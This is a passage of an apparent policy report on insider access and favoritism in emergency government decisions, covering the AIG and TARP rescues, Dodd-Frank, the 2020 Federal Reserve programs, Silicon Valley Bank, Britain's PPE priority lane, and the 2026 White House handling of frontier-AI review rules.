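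About 80 percent of respondents said the government's intervention had made them less confident about investing. The figure was 95 percent among people who opposed intervention in general and about 75 percent among those who favored it. The second group did not object to government rescues in principle, so something about this particular rescue must have bothered them.

Favoritism could explain that, but so could the inconsistency of saving AIG a day after letting Lehman fail, or the fear that things were worse than officials admitted. The survey also measured confidence in investing, which is only loosely related to whether people think officials have the right to decide.

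Some of the damage faded quickly. The share of people who were less confident because of the intervention fell to 67 percent in March 2009 and 62 percent in June, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Financial survey concludes*. Trust in the government rose by 11 percentage points between December and June, probably partly because a new president took office in January. Trust in the financial system recovered much less, from 20 percent in December 2008 to 23 percent a year later, according to the Kellogg School (2010).

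Baxter quotes Bernanke as saying in December 2009 that the AIG rescue "obviously has hurt the Federal Reserve in the public's view".

### Insiders, bailouts, bonuses and the recession

The public distrusted the government before the rescues began. Wallach notes that President Bush's approval rating fell from about 33 percent at the start of 2008 to 26 percent by October. When Paulson asked for emergency powers, he compared the crisis to a war, which reminded many people of the case for invading Iraq.

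Many people objected to bailouts regardless of who arranged them. The Tea Party, a conservative protest movement that began in 2009, grew partly out of anger at a plan to help homeowners who had fallen behind on their mortgages, and those homeowners were not insiders. A more open process with more independent advisers would not have satisfied people who thought nobody should get such help.

Other people were angry that homeowners got so little. According to Wallach, the government's main homeowner program promised 3 million permanent mortgage modifications and had delivered about 230,000 after a year. Paulson and Geithner thought helping homeowners would distract them from saving the banks. Occupy Wall Street, which began in 2011, attacked the banks' wealth and political power from the left. It came closer to charging favoritism, but it was also protesting inequality and the lack of jobs.

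The public reaction to a payment had little to do with its size, as the AIG bonuses show. In March 2009 AIG paid retention bonuses to employees of the subsidiary that had sold the swaps. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel, the Treasury later withheld $0.2 billion because of these bonuses, compared with the $62 billion that AIG's trading partners received. Within weeks the House voted for a 90 percent tax on such bonuses, with 328 members in favor. The Senate let the bill drop, and many of the largest recipients gave their money back.

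The employees' contracts predated the rules on pay at rescued companies, and canceling them would probably have violated the Constitution. No official had done a friend a favor, but people were furious because the payments seemed to reward those who had caused the disaster. The names of the trading partners came out in the same month, so polls from that spring cannot show how much damage came from the payments and how much from the release of the names.

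The recession was another cause. Unemployment was just under 10 percent in 2010. In a 2011 survey by the same Chicago and Northwestern researchers, nearly 60 percent of respondents said they were angry or very angry about the economic situation, according to the Kellogg School. That was the highest share since the first months of the crisis, although the bank rescues were more than two years old.

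Suspicion of insider dealing was therefore one of several causes of the lost trust, and nobody has measured how much it contributed. The survey question about Paulson is the best evidence that it had an effect of its own, because people answered it before they knew about the bonuses or the list of banks.

### What happened to politicians who supported TARP

Members of Congress expected voters to punish them for supporting a bailout. On September 29, 2008, five weeks before an election, the House rejected the first version of the TARP bill by 228 votes to 205. Of the 41 members the Washington Times (2008) counted as facing the hardest races, 78 percent voted no, compared with 53 percent of the whole House. The pattern held in both parties, with 17 of 20 endangered Republicans and 15 of 21 endangered Democrats opposed. Congress passed a revised bill four days later.

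Voters punished supporters of the bailout less than members of Congress had feared. The Hill's *A ‘yes’ on bailout doesn’t mean a ‘no’* found that few supporters lost their seats that November, and those who did were already in serious trouble.

TARP was still unpopular by the next election. Heimlich (2010), in *Tough Votes, Mixed Support*, reports a Pew Research Center poll in which 49 percent of the public said they were less likely to vote for a candidate who had supported it, 14 percent said they were more likely to, and 32 percent said it made no difference. Among Republicans, 63 percent said they were less likely to vote for such a candidate.

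What voters did was different. The Monkey Cage's *Which Roll Call Votes Hurt the Democrats?* (2010) estimated how four controversial votes affected Democratic incumbents who faced an opponent in 2010:

| Vote in favor of | Estimated loss in share of the vote |
|---|---|
| Health care reform | 4.5 percentage points |
| The economic stimulus | 2.8 points |
| Limits on carbon emissions (cap-and-trade) | 2.1 points |
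| TARP | Small and not statistically significant |

The Monkey Cage suggests that Democrats had political cover on TARP because a Republican president had proposed it and many Republicans had voted for it. If both parties share the blame, voters have no other major party to switch to. Voters angry at an insider network that served presidents of both parties would have the same problem.

The estimate probably understates how many votes members lost by supporting TARP. Members who expected to lose votes over it had mostly voted no, so those who voted yes tended to be at less risk. The analysis also leaves out Republicans, whose voters disliked TARP the most, and it cannot count members who lost a primary or retired. The safest reading is that Democrats did not lose many votes over TARP in the general election, although it angered many people.

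### Geithner's case for unpopular rescues

Geithner did not expect the rescues to be popular. He wrote, in a line Wallach quotes, that in a financial crisis "what feels just and fair is the opposite of what's required" for a just outcome.

Suppose a bank has gambled and lost, and the government makes its lenders take a 20 percent loss. This seems fair, since they chose to lend to it. But lenders to other banks now fear the same treatment, so they withdraw their money first. Sound banks then run short of cash and stop lending, and businesses that never gambled lay off workers. On this reasoning, paying the first bank's lenders in full rewards people who do not deserve it, but it may protect many more people who did nothing wrong.

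Geithner and Paulson concluded that the best way to win public acceptance was to end the crisis. In Scharpf's terms, they were relying on output legitimacy. The run on money market funds after Lehman's failure is good evidence for their argument.

Wallach accepts that people care more about results than process in the long run, but thinks officials neglected the short run. Output legitimacy, which comes from good results, is also hard to earn by preventing a disaster. Voters could see that unemployment was high and the banks had survived, but they could not see the depression that had been avoided.

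Geithner's argument is also narrower than his critics and defenders often assume. It is a reason to protect creditors who might otherwise run, but it does not explain why officials had to get advice from firms that stood to gain, why they kept so few records of how they reached their decisions, or why homeowners had to wait. It offers some support for keeping the banks' names secret in December 2008, but not for worrying about what Congress would think of an executive's bonus.

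### Would a failed attempt at shared sacrifice have helped?

The Congressional Oversight Panel answered Geithner more directly, writing that even a failed attempt to make Wall Street share the cost of saving AIG might have made the government more credible and persuaded people that the rescue was for their benefit.

This fits Tyler's research on fair procedures. But the Panel offered no evidence of its own and said only that the effort "might" have helped. A public demand for sacrifice could have started the run that Geithner feared, especially if lenders saw it fail. A private demand would have been safer, but it could build trust only once people learned of it.

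In November 2008 the New York Fed privately asked for discounts and did not get them, and the request made the government look worse when the details came out. Baxter told the House committee's staff, "I don't know why we even bothered to ask." An effort that the negotiators thought pointless was unlikely to persuade the public. To win trust, officials would have needed to make a serious request and publish an account of it once the danger had passed.

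Officials could also have gained trust in ways that carried little risk of panic. Wallach recommends that they follow clear procedures when a decision takes weeks rather than hours, keep records of their reasons, and explain to the public why helping a particular firm protects everyone else. He thinks hostile watchdogs help too. Barofsky and the Panel criticized the rescues harshly but did not find serious self-dealing, and Wallach thinks this supported the officials better than praise would have. But few voters read audits, and the Pew poll shows that TARP was still very unpopular in June 2010, after both watchdogs had been at work for more than a year.

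### Did lost trust limit what the government could do next?

Wallach's main example is a 2009 program in which the Treasury and private investors would jointly buy troubled assets from banks. Investors liked the idea at first. Then the press and Barofsky attacked it as a possible rip-off of taxpayers, and Congress quickly added conditions. Wallach argues that investors learned not to rely on the Treasury, because Congress and the public distrusted it so much that the terms could change at any time. He blames the program's failure on this lack of legitimacy.

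The program was vulnerable to accusations of insider dealing from the start because BlackRock and two other investment firms had helped to design it. It is therefore the clearest case in which relying on insiders later lost the government a policy option. Distrust may not have been the only reason the program failed, since banks also had less need to sell their assets as markets recovered.

In December 2008 Bernanke suggested that the Federal Reserve adopt a formal inflation target of 2 percent to help the economy. Good Authority, an outlet for political scientists, reports that Kohn warned his colleagues that a target would do no good if Congress repudiated it. The Fed waited until 2012 to adopt one. This is weak evidence that the rescues had limited the Fed's freedom to act, because some members of its interest-rate committee disliked the idea anyway, and the Fed would have needed to consult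 Congress on it even in good times.

Wallach's greater worry is that Congress might have refused to help American banks again. They might have needed help if the euro had collapsed after Greece nearly defaulted in 2010. Congress had already banned the Treasury from repeating its guarantee of money market funds, even though the guarantee had worked, and in 2010 it restricted the Federal Reserve's power to rescue individual firms. Nobody can test Wallach's prediction, but the House did reject TARP in its first vote, in the middle of a panic.

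Public anger did much less to stop officials who already had money and legal authority. President Obama made Geithner his Treasury Secretary and later reappointed Bernanke. In April 2009, a month after the uproar over the bonuses, the Treasury committed up to $29.8 billion more to AIG. It could do so because Congress had approved the money the previous October, before most of the anger built up.

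## Did later rules prevent the same problems in later crises?

Congress responded to public anger over the rescues with the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, which rewrote much of American financial regulation and limited what officials can do in an emergency. Those limits applied during the market panic at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic in March 2020 and again when Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. The best evidence on favoritism, however, comes from outside finance, in the British government's purchases of protective equipment in 2020. The government put suppliers that politicians and officials had recommended in a separate queue, so researchers can compare how they and the other suppliers fared.

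### What the Dodd-Frank Act changed

The Federal Reserve kept much of its emergency power. According to the Congressional Research Service, the basic conditions for an emergency loan are the same as in 2008. But the Federal Reserve can now lend only through programs with "broad-based eligibility", rather than to any "individual, partnership, or corporation" it chooses. The Treasury Secretary must approve each program first.

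The statute, reprinted in Finance Train's *Dodd-Frank Act*, excludes any program designed to take assets off the books of "a single and specific company" or to help one company avoid bankruptcy. That description fits the Bear Stearns rescue and Maiden Lane III almost exactly. The Federal Reserve (2015) acknowledged in a letter to Senator David Vitter that it had lost the authority to aid a failing firm. Its rule from the same year requires at least five firms to be eligible for a program.

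Other parts of the law address conflicts of interest, secrecy and the lack of alternatives in 2008:

- The Federal Reserve must tell two congressional committees about emergency lending within seven days. It must publish borrowers' names and terms a year after a program ends.
- GAO may audit emergency programs. The law also ordered the two GAO reviews of 2011, on the Federal Reserve's crisis lending and on its governance.
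- The three directors who represent the banks on each Reserve Bank's board no longer vote on who becomes its president. Banks still elect three of the six directors who do vote.
- The FDIC can take over a failing financial company such as AIG and make its creditors share the losses.

The disclosure rule would have done little to reduce the secrecy over AIG. Congress and the press got the names of AIG's trading partners within four months, but the rule lets the Federal Reserve wait more than a year. It covers firms that borrow from the Federal Reserve, and it is unclear whether it would also have covered the banks that AIG paid with borrowed money.

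### The objection from the officials of 2008

Bernanke, Geithner and Paulson think the law made the next panic harder to stop. In an article quoted in Raw Story's *Three officials who fought the financial crisis* (2019), they accepted that safeguards against a panic starting had improved, but wrote that officials' emergency powers were "in many ways even weaker than they were in 2007." G30's *Managing the Next Financial Crisis*, by a group of financiers, officials and economists that Geithner helped to lead, urged governments to strengthen those powers while times were normal.

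Their concern is easiest to see in a case like AIG's, where one failing firm could bring down others. A program open to many firms is a clumsy way to help one, and the Federal Reserve cannot legally lend to an insolvent firm. Walker (2016) adds that officials would need Congress's approval for a new debt guarantee program like the one the FDIC ran for banks in 2008.

Some members of Congress thought the limits were still too loose. Jeb Hensarling, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, said the law had "tried but failed to rein in" emergency lending, according to the Congressional Research Service. The House twice passed bills to tighten the limits, but neither became law. Janet Yellen, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said such restrictions would "essentially repeal" the Fed's remaining ability to act in a crisis.

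The events of March 2020 only partly settled this debate. Investors again fled money market funds, which Congress had banned the Treasury from guaranteeing. The Federal Reserve instead lent to banks that bought the funds' assets, and on March 27 Congress temporarily lifted the ban. Officials therefore got around one of the limits within days. But no large financial firm came close to failing that spring, so the episode did not show what officials would do if a firm like AIG were about to fail.

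### The Federal Reserve's programs in 2020

On March 23, 2020, the Federal Reserve announced that it would buy companies' bonds, which it had never done before. It later capped its two bond programs at $750 billion. The announcement calmed investors enough that companies could soon borrow normally again. The Federal Reserve made its first purchases seven weeks after the announcement and bought a total of only about $14 billion.

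The New York Fed hired BlackRock to manage the purchases, without competitive bidding, as it had for Maiden Lane III. BlackRock had an obvious conflict of interest because the Federal Reserve planned to buy shares in exchange-traded bond funds, which hold many bonds and trade like stocks, and BlackRock was the largest seller of them. About half the money that went into these funds went into BlackRock's. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin also had several calls with BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, over the weekend before the announcement.

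The safeguards were better this time. The New York Fed published its contract with BlackRock, and BlackRock gave up its fees on the BlackRock funds that the Federal Reserve held. BlackRock's share of the purchases was also close to its share of the market. BlackRock still gained when the announcement raised the value of bond funds in general, but so did its competitors.

The eligibility rules left little room for favoritism. The Federal Reserve bought bonds that matured within five years and were issued by American companies with sound credit ratings on the day before the announcement. It bought them in proportion to an index of several hundred companies, so neither BlackRock nor any official had to decide whether Apple deserved help more than Ford.

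A program like this also helps companies that do not need it. Seligson (2025) uses the food distributor Sysco as a case study and discusses the public scrutiny of the purchases. Critics objected that companies could lay off workers and pay dividends while the Federal Reserve held their bonds. Officials can set conditions when they lend to one firm, as they did with AIG, but they can hardly do so when they buy the bonds of hundreds of companies that never asked for help.

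The Federal Reserve also disclosed more than the law required. In May 2020 its chairman, Jerome Powell, promised to publish the amounts borrowed, the interest rates, and each program's costs, revenues and fees (Federal Reserve, 2020). For the programs that used money from that spring's relief act, it published participants' names and transactions every month. Companies did not suffer an obvious stigma, perhaps because appearing on a list of hundreds reveals little about any one of them. The Federal Reserve at first published only totals for its programs for securities dealers and money market funds, where naming a participant might have started a run.

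Broad programs were much slower when borrowers differed from one another. The Main Street program, for medium-sized businesses, did not open until July and lent about $17.5 billion of a possible $600 billion. Its rules had to suit thousands of companies that had no credit rating, and many of them found the terms unattractive.

Officials outside the Federal Reserve could also still lend to individual companies. Congress gave the Treasury money to lend to companies critical to national security. In July 2020 the Treasury lent $700 million to YRC, a struggling trucking company, which was most of its national security lending. A House subcommittee later reported that Defense Department staff had advised against classifying YRC as critical. YRC eventually repaid the loan, but the case suggests that restricting one agency can shift discretionary rescues to another.

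### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology startups and their investors. Customers withdrew $42 billion on Thursday, March 9, 2023, after the bank announced a large loss on its bonds. The FDIC took it over on Friday. More than 90 percent of the deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit, so many startups did not know whether they could pay their staff. Well-known venture capitalists spent the weekend publicly demanding a rescue.

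On Sunday evening officials announced that all the bank's depositors would get their money, as would those at Signature Bank in New York. The law normally requires the FDIC to choose the cheapest way of handling a failed bank, which can leave large depositors with losses. It allows an exception if two thirds of the FDIC's board and two thirds of the Federal Reserve Board find that the cheapest way would endanger the financial system, and the Treasury Secretary agrees after consulting the president. Yellen, by then Treasury Secretary, approved the exception after both boards voted for it unanimously.

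The Federal Reserve also opened a program that lent to any eligible bank for up to a year. It valued the bonds that banks pledged as collateral at par, even if their market price had fallen. The program met Dodd-Frank's requirement of broad eligibility, and officials set it up over a weekend. Its terms were generous enough that in late 2023 some banks borrowed from it just to deposit the money at the Federal Reserve at a higher interest rate, until the Federal Reserve raised the program's rate in January 2024.

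Officials treated the bank's investors and managers much as Dodd-Frank's supporters would have wanted. Shareholders and some bondholders got no protection, and the senior managers lost their jobs. The FDIC initially estimated that protecting uninsured depositors would cost about $16 billion, and it charged the cost to other banks, mostly large ones.

The rescued depositors did much better than depositors at some smaller banks. A few days after the rescue, Senator James Lankford of Oklahoma asked Yellen whether large deposits at his state's community banks were now safe too. She replied that they would get the same treatment only if officials found a danger to the whole system. In October 2024 a small bank in Lindsay, Oklahoma, failed, and the FDIC initially paid depositors half of their money above the insurance limit.

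This is unequal treatment, but size explains it at least as well as connections do. Signature's customers got the same protection, though most were not Silicon Valley investors. Officials were also watching withdrawals at other regional banks that weekend. But the exception depends on a judgment about danger to the system, and customers who can reach the Treasury over a weekend have a better chance of influencing that judgment.

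The public learned who the largest depositors were when the FDIC released their names by mistake in response to a records request from Bloomberg. The list included the cryptocurrency company Circle, which had about $3.3 billion in the bank, and the venture capital firm Sequoia.

Two features of the 2008 crisis also returned. Until the day Silicon Valley Bank failed, its chief executive, Greg Becker, sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised the bank. On March 16, after Yellen and Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan discussed a plan, eleven large banks deposited $30 billion in First Republic, which was also in trouble. First Republic failed anyway on May 1, and JPMorgan bought it in an FDIC auction.

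### Britain's high priority lane

In March 2020 hospitals around the world were competing for personal protective equipment (PPE) such as masks, gowns and gloves. The British government asked businesses for help and received offers from more than 15,000 suppliers, more than officials could keep up with. Ministers and members of parliament kept asking what had happened to offers they had passed on, and a senior health official decided to send these offers to a separate mailbox. Staff called it the VIP lane, and later the high priority lane. The lane ran until May.

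Offers in both queues went through the same eight checks before a contract, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), by Britain's public spending watchdog. The results were very different. Hallett (2026), in *Module 5 Report*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's account of government purchasing, gives later figures:

| Source and queue | Suppliers | Suppliers that won contracts | Success rate |
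|---|---|---|---|
| National Audit Office, high priority | 493 | 47 | 9.5% |
| National Audit Office, ordinary | 14,892 | 104 | 0.7% |
| Hallett, high priority | 430 | 54 | 12.6% |
| Hallett, ordinary | 15,194 | 160 | 1.1% |

Suppliers in the high priority lane were almost 14 times as likely as other suppliers to win a contract by the first count, and about 12 times as likely by the second. Hallett puts the second figure at 13, using rounded percentages. The number of winners changed because the records were poor. The auditors found staff had not always noted who referred a supplier, and Smyth (2025), a health minister, was still correcting the list five years later.

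Suppliers in the lane gained their advantage before the formal checks. Officials tried to contact them within 24 hours and gave each one a caseworker, who could help fix an incomplete offer. Prices were moving so fast that officials generally stopped considering an offer credible after two weeks, so many offers from outside the lane expired while waiting. The lane had about 7 percent of the purchasing team's staff (38 of 508) for fewer than 3 percent of the suppliers.

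Max Cairnduff, who led the lane in April and May, suggested in an e-mail that when two offers were otherwise equal, "some weighting to the VIP is helpful." The team that checked the equipment refused. Cairnduff later told the inquiry that he had been wrong and had "lost perspective" because of the number of cases.

### Were the referred offers better?

A difference in success rates does not prove favoritism, because politicians may have referred better offers. This was the officials' main defense. Chris Hall, a manager on the purchasing team, told the inquiry of a "really big qualitative difference" between the two queues. Contracts from the lane were also larger on average, making up 31 percent of the health department's PPE contracts but 49 percent of the spending, about £4.2 billion.

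Much of the evidence points the other way. Hallett found that nearly two thirds of the people whose referrals led to contracts had not checked the supplier. Only 11 percent of the lane's contracts were with manufacturers, compared with 28 percent of the others, so the government paid a middleman more often when it used the lane. Average prices in the lane were higher for every type of PPE. After officials finished their checks in 2023, 21 of the lane's contracts (about 18 percent) and 19 of the others (about 7 percent) had a quality problem.

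The price comparison is weak evidence because it ignores differences in product and delivery date, and the lane operated when prices were highest. The quality figures are stronger evidence. If ministers' contacts had been a good guide to reliable suppliers, the contracts that came through them should have gone wrong less often. Duchin and Sosyura found a similar pattern in TARP, where investments in connected banks did worse than the rest.

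Fifteen of the 36 people who referred successful suppliers had a connection to the governing Conservative Party, and none had a connection to another party. Labour and Liberal Democrat politicians could also refer suppliers. Rachel Reeves, then a Labour spokeswoman, referred about 20, and officials rejected them all. But at first officials told mainly ministers and their advisers about the lane, and most referrals came from ministers' offices.

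One of the winners was Meller Designs, a fashion company whose owner was a friend of the cabinet minister Michael Gove and a donor to his leadership campaign. When officials did not answer the company's offers, the owner contacted Gove's office and later spoke to Gove. Officials then told one another in e-mails that the owner had "Michael Gove's ear", and the company won seven contracts worth about £164 million. Gove says he had no influence on the awards, and nobody has shown that he did. The e-mails suggest that junior staff knew about the friendship and let it affect how they handled the offer, without Gove having to ask for a favor.

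### What the government, the court and the inquiry said

The UK government's *Statement on government procurement following this week’s NAO report* gave much the same defense as American officials did in 2008. It said that the quickest legal competition takes 25 days and that hospitals could not wait that long. It also said that the mailbox was open to all members of parliament and helped officials assess offers from more credible sources, and that all suppliers faced the same checks. It noted that the auditors had found no evidence that ministers took part in purchasing decisions.

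The urgency justified buying without competition, but it did not justify answering some suppliers first because a politician had referred them. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland were short of the same equipment in the same weeks, and Hallett found no equivalent of this priority lane in any of them. An expert witness knew of none in any other country.

Two campaign groups took the government to the High Court over nine contracts with three suppliers (*Good Law Project Ltd v The Secretary of State for Health*, 2022). The government argued that emergency buying removed or modified its duty to treat suppliers equally. The judge ruled that the priority lane had breached that duty and was unlawful. But she thought the same companies would probably have won these contracts without it, according to Local Government Lawyer (2022), and she declined to issue a formal declaration against the government.

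The ruling is consistent with the inquiry's figures, because the companies in court had large quantities to sell and might have succeeded in either queue. The harm fell mainly on suppliers whose offers nobody read in time, and on hospitals that might have received those suppliers' equipment sooner.

Hallett reached a similar verdict in July 2026. She found no cronyism or corruption by ministers or officials in the final decisions on contracts, but concluded that the lane was "inherently biased" towards people with government connections. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 'In Brief' summary* (2026) blames a lack of readiness "rather than ill-intention". One chapter, on PPE Medpro, is still secret. The company won contracts worth more than £200 million after a referral to the lane and is under criminal investigation, according to Courthouse News' *UK entered pandemic unprepared and wasted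 billions, Covid inquiry finds*.

### What the inquiry found about groupthink

In its first report, published in July 2024, the inquiry said that "groupthink" had often undermined the advice the government received on preparing for a pandemic. Advisers had concentrated on influenza and had too little freedom to disagree. The inquiry recommended "red teams" of people from outside government to challenge official plans. This is close to what Janis proposed, and outsiders are more likely than an assigned devil's advocate to have real doubts.

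The inquiry's second report, in November 2025, describes a different problem after the pandemic began. Markson's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reports its finding that a "toxic and chaotic culture" at the center of government made advice and decisions worse. Radio Royal's *All four UK governments failed to appreciate scale of Covid pandemic threat* quotes its finding that "the loudest voices prevailed" and that colleagues, particularly women, were often ignored.

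These people disliked one another, so they were not protecting a cohesive group's unity when they failed to hear objections. This fits the research showing that a group's leader and procedures matter more than its cohesion. The inquiry also recommended open recruitment to the government's scientific advisory group, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025). That would bring in people with different knowledge, but they would still need a chair who let them speak.

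### Which safeguards held up under time pressure?

Open eligibility did the most to prevent favoritism. It caused almost no delay when officials could use an existing measure, such as a credit rating or a list of insured banks, but it added months to the Main Street program. British officials could have sorted offers of PPE by quantity, product and delivery date, though they could not have accepted every offer. They did something similar to expand British production, looking for manufacturers that could make PPE in bulk, and the first deliveries arrived 25 days after the team began work. Officials recorded performance problems in 29 percent of these contracts, compared with 56 percent of contracts with suppliers in China.

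The lane slowed the government down. According to an internal update from April 2020, requests from VIPs were "obstructing progress of more viable opportunities" with larger manufacturers. If ministers had also stopped calling, removing the lane would probably have saved time.

Prompt disclosure worked at the Federal Reserve but failed in Britain, where the health department missed the 30-day deadline for 504 of 535 PPE contracts, or 94 percent. Staff had to collect the details by hand from e-mails and several computer systems. Northern Ireland, with only 48 contracts, was late for 7. The Federal Reserve had fewer kinds of transaction to report and already held the data in one place. Disclosure therefore need not delay a rescue, but agencies have to build the reporting system before the crisis.

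Advance approval was a limited check in practice. Stephen Barclay, the British minister in charge of public spending, told the inquiry that he approved large purchases although he was "deeply uncomfortable", because the health department said that stocks were about to run out. In July 2020 another minister complained of having less than a day to approve more than £1 billion for laboratories. In the United States, Mnuchin was already working with Powell on the programs, so the Treasury's approval caused little delay in 2020 but also added no independent view. The approval requirement gave Mnuchin more power in December 2020, when he closed several programs that the Federal Reserve wanted to keep.

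Rules on conflicts of interest and recusal often missed the conflicts that mattered. Ayanda Capital, which won a £252.5 million contract for masks, truthfully declared no conflicts because the form asked only about ties to the health department. Its adviser had been on a trade department board, and a trade official vouched for him. The form could easily have asked about ties to any part of government. In the United States, the presidents of the Dallas and Boston Feds traded investments during 2020 while they helped set policy. The Federal Reserve's rules did not forbid most of this trading, and the Fed tightened them only after both men had left in 2021.

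Audits after the event do not slow the response to an emergency, and they produced most of what the public knows about all these cases. But they depend on records. The National Audit Office said it could not give assurance that officials had managed the risks properly, because too many files did not explain why officials had chosen a supplier. Audits also recover little money. The health department estimates it lost £256 million to PPE fraud, and by December 2024 it had recovered about £63 million.

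## How much does US AI policy already depend on personal access?

The record of how the US government dealt with AI companies in 2026 is much thinner than the record of the 2008 rescues. Investigators of those rescues had calendars, e-mails and sworn testimony. For 2026 there are a few published documents and many news reports that quote unnamed officials. These reports leave little doubt that some executives and investors can reach President Donald Trump within hours. Showing that their access changed a decision is harder, because it requires a decision that came out differently after the contact and no better explanation for the difference.

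Most of the decisions concerned frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Trump began his second term by scrapping his predecessor's order on AI oversight, and his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, the venture capitalist David Sacks, wanted as little regulation as possible. Sacks left that post in late March 2026. In April, the developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find very complex software flaws and work out how to exploit them, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by early May the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models.

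### The order that Trump did not sign in May

On May 20, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. It canceled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already on their way (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the country's lead over China.

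*Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) compares news organizations' conflicting accounts of who changed Trump's mind. Politico and others reported that Sacks called Trump on Thursday morning and surprised White House staff. The Washington Post reported that calls from Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, together persuaded Trump. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) also reports that all three men spoke with him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Semafor adds that the push succeeded because Musk and others appealed to officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

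Musk called the Post's account false. He wrote that he still did not know what the order contained and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign it. Meta said Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump only afterwards. Without phone records, the charge against Musk and Zuckerberg remains an allegation.

The evidence about Sacks is better. According to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), Sacks had attended official briefings on the order that week and reportedly said he would not oppose it. He then told Trump that a voluntary review could slow new models and that a later administration could make it mandatory. One official told reporters that Sacks had called "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it". Trump explained backing off by citing the lead over China, which is also one of the arguments the press attributed to Sacks.

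The call from Sacks explains the timing of the cancellation and Trump's criticism of the order better than two other explanations do. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation", but that dislike predated Thursday and had not stopped him from scheduling the ceremony. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* mentions reports that he canceled because several top chief executives could not come. Their absence might have been a reason to choose another day, but it does not explain why he criticized the order itself.

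That week, more than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, published a public letter urging him to require tests of powerful models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, supported the voluntary version. Sacks, who was no longer AI adviser, prevailed for a time over both companies and over officials who had negotiated the text for weeks.

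### What the phone calls changed

Trump signed the order privately on June 2, twelve days after postponing it. The draft had leaked, so readers can compare it with the final text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Both versions set up a review of "covered frontier models", meaning models with especially advanced hacking abilities. "Trusted partners" are organizations that get such a model early so they can strengthen their defenses.

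| Provision | May draft | June order |
|---|---|---|
| Government's access before other trusted partners get the model | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Commerce Department's role | Agencies consult the head of its standards institute | Agencies consult the Commerce Secretary, through the head of the institute |
| Who decides which models count | Director of the National Security Agency | Same |
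| Who selects trusted partners | Developer and government together | Same |
| Does it authorize compulsory licensing? | No | No |

The first change matters most. If a developer planned to give a new model to its partners on September 1, the government could have asked for the model as early as June 3 under the draft, but no earlier than August 2 under the signed order.

It is unclear how much of this change Sacks caused. Technology companies had already been pushing to cut the 90 days to 14, so officials might have shortened the period anyway. The final text also did nothing new to address Sacks's fear that the review would become mandatory, since the draft already ruled out compulsory licensing in the same words. The Commerce Department's larger role probably had more to do with a dispute inside the government than with Sacks. Kahn cites a report that the department wanted to keep its lead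 in testing models, while the intelligence agencies wanted the job for themselves.

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, quotes Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance. Cooksey thought Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document. That seems right, since the call probably delayed the order by twelve days and may have helped to shorten the review, but did not stop the policy. Newsday reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the signed version.

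Frazier and Rozenshtein are more worried about how Trump made the decision than about the delay. They acknowledge reasonable objections to the order. A 90-day review is a long delay in a fast-moving industry, and officials who help choose trusted partners can favor some companies over others. But officials had no reliable procedure for settling such disagreements, so the outcome depended on whom the president had talked to last.

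### The review rules that only some companies saw

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the review. On August 3 a White House official told reporters that they had finished on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day officials went over the framework with invited companies and said they would not publish it.

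The guests included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). But *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the conversations. Both accounts can be true if officials included a few small companies but left out most of them.

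People who attended described some of the contents to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. During the review, even a developer's employees would have limited access to its model.

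Smaller companies complained that they could not prepare for rules they had not seen. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that companies working with open models did not know whether they could submit them for review. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models if those came to look "government-approved". Others thought the exclusion could help developers trying to catch up by leaving them with fewer obligations. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) also warns that security could suffer because companies may not volunteer for a review they know little about.

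The White House official replied that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three that had seen the draft. The official added that just because documents were unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Neither statement explains why officials kept the framework private. The June order classifies the test of hacking abilities, with good reason, since the test could reveal what the government knows about dangerous models. But the order does not classify the framework, which covers matters such as confidentiality and how a company asks for a review.

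Critics included people who usually disagree about regulation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about overregulation, objected to a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, said the framework could not work if only technology companies knew what was in it. The group helped lead a coalition of more than 25 organizations that asked the White House in September to publish the framework. The White House had not done so as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

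In this case the access was valuable in itself, because the invited companies learned the rules and their competitors did not. It is not known whether they also shaped the rules. The leaked draft of the executive order showed what had changed after the calls. A similar test of the framework would require the draft that the three developers saw, their comments and the final version.

### A one-page accord with six companies

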